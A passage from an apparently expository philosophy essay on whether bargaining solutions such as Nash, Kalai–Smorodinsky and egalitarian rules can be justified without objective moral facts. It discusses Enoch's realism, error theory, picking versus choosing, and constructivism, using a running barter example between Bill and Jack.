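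These examples make it hard to believe that moral conflicts generally differ from conflicts of preference. Enoch can answer that he needs the difference to hold only in some cases. But even for those cases, Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, offer an explanation that doesn't require objective moral facts. They suggest that to think an action right is to think that it takes proper account of everyone's preferences. Someone who insists on tennis only because the preference is their own doesn't take proper account of the other person's. But someone who refuses to torture a dog has, if we agree with them, already taken the other person's preference into account and found that it shouldn't prevail. A noncognitivist can accept this explanation by treating moral attitudes as attitudes that help people cooperate.

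*Robust realism* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, mentions a more drastic way out. An anti-realist could revise their moral commitments and deny that people may stand their ground in moral conflicts, but they would then have to look for a compromise about the dog.

### Symmetry without moral facts

The argument doesn't refute error theory, because error theorists don't think that moral judgements report preferences. As Mancuso says, they can accept the third and fifth steps as descriptions of how people think about morality, though Enoch means them as moral truths. Enoch told Marshall that if we can't have his kind of realism, "then error theory is the way to go".

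The third step still matters to anyone who wants to use the symmetry axiom. Bill and Jack's dispute over the knife is a conflict of mere preference. The principle that people ought to settle such conflicts impartially seems to support treating the two men alike when their positions are interchangeable. But that principle is a moral one, so someone who adopts symmetry because of it can't consistently deny that there are moral facts. An error theorist needs some other ground for the axiom, such as equal bargaining skill.

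Even people who accept the moral principle get less from it than they might hope. Suppose the two people buying ice cream each get 10 units of utility from their favourite flavour and none from the other's favourite or from no ice cream. Strawberry gives 3 units to the chocolate lover and 8 to the vanilla lover.

| Method | What they buy | Utility to the chocolate lover | Utility to the vanilla lover |
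|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between their favourites | Chocolate or vanilla, with equal chances | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky or egalitarian | Strawberry with a chance of 2 in 3, otherwise chocolate | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Nash | Strawberry with a chance of 5 in 7, otherwise chocolate | 5 | 5.71 |
| Utilitarian | Strawberry | 3 | 8 |

All four methods are impartial in the sense that if the two people swapped tastes, they would also swap results. The coin toss wastes some of the possible gains, but the principle doesn't help to choose among the other three.

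Manne and Sobel's explanation of compromise is more useful to an error theorist, because it appeals to something each person stands to lose. If Bill demands everything, Jack may walk away. But this gives Bill a reason to offer Jack only enough to keep him from leaving. In some of Enoch's cases even that reason disappears, because one person can dictate what both will do. Manne and Sobel reply that dictating to people is usually wrong in itself. An error theorist can't say that, so on their view a dictator has a reason to hold back only if he happens to care.

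Someone who denies moral facts can also just prefer symmetry. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and B wants an equal split for its own sake while A wants $80. Their preferences then conflict over symmetry itself. If B followed Enoch's principle, B would have to compromise, perhaps by tossing a coin between 50–50 and 80–20, which on average gives A $65 and B $35. If B refuses because equal treatment isn't open to negotiation, B is treating it as more than a preference. An error theorist may instead refuse because error theory denies that the principle is true. But then A may refuse for the same reason, and nothing about symmetry makes B's preference count for more than A's.

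### Picking and choosing

Many useful rules have no deep justification. The British keep left and the French keep right, and neither country has made a mistake. Perhaps we can adopt a bargaining rule in the same spirit:

1. Bill and Jack would both rather have any of the rival rules than no deal.
2. When several options are acceptable and no reason favours one over the others, it is rational just to pick one.
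3. So Bill and Jack can rationally pick a rule and commit themselves to it.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser examined the second step in their essay "Picking and Choosing". As Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, they say that people "choose" when they take an option because they prefer it to the others, and "pick" when they are indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical-looking sweets from which you may take one. You would rather have one than none, but you have no reason to take any particular one.

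In a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, Pettigrew adds that people often decide how to pick. A shopper, for example, might always take the left-hand can of soup. Norms can settle how a group picks, and Pettigrew compares the rule of driving on the left to the shopper's habit.

Bill and Jack can pick between the whip and the bat. If they agree that Jack will have the book, the hat and one of these two, the outcome is (16, 2) either way, so neither man minds which it is. They can't pick a bargaining rule in the same way, because each man prefers the rules that give him more. Bill would get 14 under one version of the utilitarian solution and 6.75 under the egalitarian. So the second step of the argument doesn't apply to their choice of rule.

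An arbitrator may be indifferent between outcomes even though the parties aren't. On the printed scale, a utilitarian arbitrator is indifferent between (18, 0) and (14, 4), so she could pick either arbitrarily. But Jack would gain nothing from the first and 4 from the second, so the difference matters to him. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose (2025)* discusses cases in which reasons support several options but don't settle which of them to choose. In the barter, reasons leave the choice unsettled only for someone with no stake in the result.

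Stone's *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) distinguishes picking, randomizing, deferring and judging as ways to decide when reasons don't settle the matter. Bill and Jack could toss a coin between two rules, but this can waste some of their gains, as tossing for the whole gain would. They would also have to agree on the odds. If they defer to someone else, that person has to choose instead.

People sometimes have a good reason to fix a rule in advance, even if they can't agree on its content. Pettigrew explains how Ullmann-Margalit applies this idea to the presumption of innocence. Courts need some way to decide when the evidence is balanced, and a fixed presumption stops judges from deciding haphazardly or favouring people they like. Likewise, an arbitrator who commits to a bargaining rule before she meets Bill and Jack can't choose it to suit Jack, so she has one less way to impose a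 result. But we presume innocence rather than guilt because we would rather acquit the guilty than convict the innocent, and Bill and Jack share no such preference about who should get the knife.

A commitment may create a reason as well as break a tie. *Hard Choices* argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. A person facing such options may commit to one and so acquire a reason to stick with it, as people do with careers. A theorist could adopt scale invariance in this way and be rational to stand by it. But Bill acquires no reason from the theorist's commitment, and he has no reason to make a commitment that would leave him 2 units worse off.

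### Correctness as agreement

Constructivists would say that we have been looking for the wrong kind of reason. On their view, there is no correct rule waiting for bargainers to find it, because their agreement is what makes a rule correct:

1. A rule for dividing gains is correct if rational people would agree to it under suitable conditions, and correctness amounts to nothing more.
2. Under those conditions, rational people would agree to one particular rule.
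3. So that rule is correct, and choosing it isn't arbitrary.

This view is non-objectivist because it makes moral facts depend on us. An error theorist would reject the first step as an account of moral correctness, but could still use the second. If all rational people would agree to one rule, Bill would have a reason to accept it, whatever we call the rule.

In such theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imaginary, simplified people choose rules in a specified setting. Their choice gives real people a reason to comply only to the extent that real people share the imaginary people's reasons. So a constructivist has to describe a setting that leads to a single rule, and then show that Bill and Jack share the reasons of the people in it.

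| Setting | What Bill and Jack would agree on |
|---|---|
| Both are rational and either can refuse | Any deal on the frontier that gives both a gain |
| They take turns making offers, with a tiny risk of collapse | (12, 5) |
| They bid for the right to propose, as in Moulin's auction | (11.17, 5.28) |
| Neither knows which man he will be, and the printed utilities are on a common scale | Any deal from (18, 0) to (14, 4) |

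The first setting is closest to Bill and Jack's real situation but doesn't lead to a single rule. The next two do, but Bill and Jack share the imaginary bargainers' reasons only if the same procedure binds them. In the last setting, each man wants the largest total because he might be on either side, whereas the real Bill already knows which side he is on.

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thinks this difficulty is general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his argument that theorists can get a single answer only by setting aside the differences in values that made an agreement necessary. If the imaginary people resemble real ones, they may agree that any of several social contracts would be better than none, but they will rank those contracts differently. Messina and Wiens similarly trace the failure to the "modest resources" of rationality rather than to contractarians asking for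 too much.

A constructivist can instead build more into rationality, but this may bring in moral premises. In Gauthier's theory, people leave the state of nature by becoming "fully rational", which means pursuing mutual advantage instead of only their own. Uzan-Milofsky objects that this kind of rationality already contains the demands of impartiality. Bill could be perfectly good at getting what he wants without being rational in Gauthier's sense.

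The most defensible form of constructivism accepts a partial answer. Swapping only the book and the pen is an incorrect deal, because rational people would move to one they both prefer. Among the deals that remain, there is no further fact about which is correct. This view is coherent, and it implies that Bill and Jack make no mistake whichever of these deals they reach. But it doesn't settle which one they should choose, and that is what they disagree about.

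### Neutral procedure or contestable ideal

Defenders of axiomatic bargaining as a neutral procedure can respond with the weaker claim that the theory narrows the choice of rule and makes its premises visible, even if it doesn't prove that one rule is uniquely rational.

The axioms do narrow the range of possible deals. Bill and Jack need no moral premise to reject every deal below the frontier, and if they also accept symmetry and scale invariance, they may have little left to disagree about.

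Knowing a solution's premises is useful even to selfish people. Suppose that Jack asks for equal gains and Bill agrees, then proposes measuring them in pens. Jack would end up with 1.64. If Jack knows that the egalitarian solution depends on the units, he will settle the unit before he agrees to equality. He may even prefer the Nash solution, which gives him 5 whatever units they use.

However, the theory makes some premises easier to see than others. Anyone can read the axioms, but somebody has to choose the baseline, the parties and the restriction to utilities before the axioms apply, and a person checking a proof may never think to question those choices.

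On the opposing view, each solution expresses an ideal of fairness that the loser is free to reject. Those who hold this view still have to explain why that makes a rule worse than no rule. Suppose again that haggling would leave the two men with (10.8, 4.5). Bill may think that proportional gains are a silly ideal, but both he and Jack would still prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives them (11.17, 5.28).

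A critic can answer that many other rules would also beat haggling, but that is equally true of any rule they might use instead. A more serious worry is that calling a rule neutral can mislead people. If Bill comes to believe that only an irrational person would want more than 12, he may stop asking for 14, and Jack will profit from his mistake. The false description harms Bill here, not the ideal, since an arbitrator who said openly that she liked proportional gains would not mislead him.

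Two people who are content with a deal may start to quarrel once somebody tells them which ideal it stands for. This is a practical reason to say less about the ideal, but it doesn't make the rule neutral.

Contesting an ideal also means something different if there are no moral facts. For a realist, it means arguing about whether the ideal is right, so the choice among bargaining solutions becomes a question for moral philosophy. An error theorist thinks this question has no answer. Bill and Jack can find out what each ideal implies and which one each prefers, but if they still disagree, they can only bargain.

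Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether the parties can refuse. If they can refuse and are using a known procedure, a correct forecast gives each of them a reason to settle that doesn't depend on an ideal of fairness. If an arbitrator's decision binds them, the view that the rule expresses a contestable ideal is more accurate. Bill can follow every step of Nash's proof and still want 14. He will take 12 because the arbitrator won't let him have more, and the axioms give him no further reason to accept it.
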